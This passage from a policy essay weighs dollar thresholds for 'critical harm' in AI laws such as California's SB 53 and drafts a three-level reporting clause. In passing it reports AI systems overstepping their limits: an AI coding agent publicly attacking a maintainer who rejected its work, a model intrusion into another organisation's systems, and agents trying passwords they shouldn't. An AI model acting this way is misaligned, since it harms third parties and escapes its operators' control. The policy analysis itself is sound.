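Losses can also grow after an early estimate, which often covers only the first victims. If supply chains amplify losses as they did after NotPetya, a direct loss of $250 million could become a total of about $1 billion. Many small incidents can also share one cause, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause. Adding up related losses addresses the worry better than a lower threshold would, because it doesn't treat unrelated small losses as critical.

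### The case for a higher limit

A developer has limited staff, and analysts who study hundreds of $20 million scenarios have less time for the few that could cost $100 billion. This is a good reason not to set the limit at $10 million, but a weak argument against $1 billion. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) reports that the Jaguar Land Rover attack was the most damaging cyber incident ever recorded in the UK, so few cyber incidents there would reach a $1 billion limit.

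Disputes over attribution are harder to dismiss. Investigators will spend months establishing what an AI system contributed to a $5 billion loss, because so much depends on the answer. For a $20 million loss, an inquiry could cost a large fraction of the loss itself. Criminals also rarely explain which tools they used. Attribution can fail even in well-publicised cases, as when an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work and nobody could identify the agent's operator or model.

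Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, a lower limit adds only a modest burden, because developers just have to write about more scenarios. If a law forbids the release of risky models, a $1 billion limit alone would be too strict, but this can be fixed by capping the acceptable probability of such a loss. Raising the limit to $100 billion instead would make the law lenient about every cyber event on record.

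On balance, $1 billion is a better lower limit than the alternatives. It is close to the level of loss at which insurance becomes scarce, and it includes the events that a government has had to help with. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's third category out of five, which it describes as systemic, starts at a similar level, £1 billion (about $1.3 billion). This offers slight support for the limit, though the similarity may partly reflect a preference for round numbers.

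### Why confirmed loss is a poor trigger for reports

A figure that works for defining critical harm can fail badly as a condition for reporting. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied them to ten cases, most of them documented incidents. They asked at which step each case would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would differ.

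Five of the ten led to escalation, which means that countries need to coordinate. Two led to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
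| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI involvement unconfirmed | No action |
| Military use of AI to select targets | No action |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | No action |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate |

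The study gives no dollar loss for any of the ten. A regulator with a $1 billion trigger would have had nothing to measure in most of them. Gomez and colleagues decided against making economic impact a separate criterion because such a threshold would exclude non-financial harm.

The main problem is that nobody sees the whole event. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights or used the model to get help with a weapon, but the damage happens later, on other people's systems. The victims see the damage but don't know the model was involved. If the law requires a report only after a confirmed loss, the developer has little reason to look for losses and can truthfully say it knows of none.

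Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm has occurred when three conditions hold: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. In their framework, help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of developer control all lead to immediate escalation. The Hugging Face intrusion happened after they finished their analysis, but it would count as loss of developer control.

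The Moltbook case was a near miss. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed because the people who found the fault happened to be honest. An attacker could have done a great deal of damage with those tokens, and the fault might exist on other platforms. Under a loss threshold, the episode would still count as unimportant because the losses were small.

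Estimates also arrive too late. Parametrix published its CrowdStrike figure five days after the outage, which is unusually quick. The figure for Jaguar Land Rover took almost two months, and more than seven months after NotPetya, the White House was still saying only "billions". California requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

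California has already faced this problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI intrusion, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. As Engadget describes it, OpenAI's proposal would make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so it would apply even if there were no loss.

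The study covers only ten incidents, which it selected itself, and it acknowledges that other assessors might judge some of them differently. It also tests its own criteria without applying the same procedure to SB 53 or the EU's rules. But the argument about who can see what information doesn't depend on the sample, and the 2026 intrusions support it.

### How the chance of a loss falls as the limit rises

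The size of the limit also determines what probability a regulator should tolerate. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor:

N(L) = N₀ × (L₀ ÷ L)^α

N(L) is the average number of losses a year above L, and N₀ is the number above some reference loss L₀. The exponent α describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI contributes to one loss above $1 billion every ten years, so N₀ is 0.1 and L₀ is $1 billion. The rate is invented because there is no record from which to estimate a real one.

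| Limit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 a year | 10 a year | 100 a year |
| $500 million | Once in 7 years | Once in 5 years | Once in 3.5 years |
| $1 billion | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| $10 billion | Once in 32 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 316 years |
| $100 billion | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
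| 5% of US GDP ($1.59 trillion) | Once in 400 years | Once in 15,900 years | Once in 634,000 years |

A legislator who raises the limit without lowering the allowed probability relaxes the rule, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose the law allows a developer a 1% chance a year of causing a loss above $1 billion, and an amendment raises the limit to $10 billion. If α is 1, a system that just meets the new rule has about a 10% chance a year of causing a loss above $1 billion. To keep the rule as strict as before, the amendment would also need to cut the allowed probability to 0.1%.

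The right adjustment depends on α. If α is 0.5, the matching probability for a $10 billion loss is 0.32%, and if α is 1.5, it is 0.03%. For a loss of 5% of American GDP, α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give annual probabilities of about 1 in 4,000, 1 in 159,000 and 1 in 6.3 million.

The exponent α also determines which losses account for most of the expected damage. When α is 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion and losses between $10 billion and $100 billion each add about $230 million to the yearly average in this example. When α is 0.5, each tenfold band adds about three times as much as the band below it, so most of the expected damage comes from rare disasters. A single cap on losses above $1 billion would then do little to control the risk of those disasters, and a regulator would need a separate cap for national catastrophes.

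Nobody knows the exponent for AI. The three cyber events are consistent with a value near 1, since all three cost at least $2.5 billion, two more than $5 billion, and one about $10 billion. But three events are far too few to establish the exponent, and these three are famous because they were large. The Department of Homeland Security warned in 2011 that historical data may not capture rare events with very large consequences. This problem seems even more likely with a new technology.

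### A clause with three levels

A rule can set separate loss thresholds for reporting, critical harm and national catastrophe instead of using one number for all three. The sums and probabilities in this draft are illustrative.

1. Reporting level. A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning that its model has entered another organisation's systems without permission, that someone has stolen a model's weights, that staff have lost the ability to direct or stop a model, or that a model has given someone substantial help towards a weapon of mass destruction. This duty applies whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. The developer must also report any other incident to which its model materially contributed if the loss seems likely to exceed $10 million.
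2. Critical harm level. Critical harm is a loss of more than $1 billion worldwide from one incident, or of more than 1% of any country's GDP if that is a smaller sum, with a minimum of $50 million. Loss includes direct loss, stolen money that victims don't recover, and output lost within a year. It excludes falls in share prices and wages lost to lawful automation. A developer must keep the yearly chance that its models materially contribute to critical harm below 1%.
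3. National catastrophe level. A national catastrophe is a loss to one country of more than 5% of GDP in output over one year, 10% in output over five years, or 15% in destroyed assets. A developer must keep the yearly chance that its models materially contribute to one below 0.001%. For countries with a GDP under $20 billion, the limit is 1%.
4. Calculation. All sums are in 2026 prices and rise with inflation. GDP means one year's GDP before the event. Losses from the same attack, fault or campaign within 12 months count as one incident.

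The two main probabilities imply similar expected losses. A 1% annual chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a 0.001% annual chance of losing $1.59 trillion is an expected loss of $15.9 million a year. In the power-law example with an exponent of 1, the $10 million reporting limit would produce about ten reports a year, which is enough to learn from and few enough for a small office to read.

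This clause would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion within three days of learning about it. An attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover would count as critical harm if an AI system had materially contributed to it. The hypothetical power outage, with a loss of 5.4% of GDP, would reach all three levels.

### Where the clause could fail

- Nobody can verify a 0.001% chance, so the regulator would in practice have to rely on tests of capabilities and safeguards. The 1% cap is less hopeless, but it still rests on expert judgement.
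- "Without permission" will cause arguments. Companies hire testers to attack their systems, and agents often try a link or a password that they shouldn't. A strict reading would bury the regulator in trivial reports, while a loose one would let a developer describe a real intrusion as a misconfigured test.
- Material contribution is hard to prove when attackers use a model that anyone can download and run privately. There may be no log of what the model did and no developer who could have noticed.
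- Loss estimates will straddle the limit. The range for Jaguar Land Rover was about 13% of the central figure on either side of its midpoint, and a similar range around $1 billion would leave the result open. The clause needs an independent body to make the estimate. The Cyber Monitoring Centre already does this in Britain, using measures such as business interruption, recovery costs and supply chain losses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* describes.
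- Small countries get weaker protection. Where GDP is below $20 billion, 5% of GDP is less than $1 billion, and no developer could show that the chance of such a modest loss is below 0.001%. The clause therefore tolerates a national catastrophe in a small country at a probability 1,000 times higher than in a large one. Even the 1% cap may be difficult to meet for dozens of small states at once.
- The clause misses harm that has no beginning. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and the anxious email users in Apollo's table would be a similar case. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators establish a normal rate for such harms and act when it rises unusually, as banks do with fraud. They would first need developers to agree on what to count and to share the data, and the developers who hold the data have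 the least reason to volunteer it.
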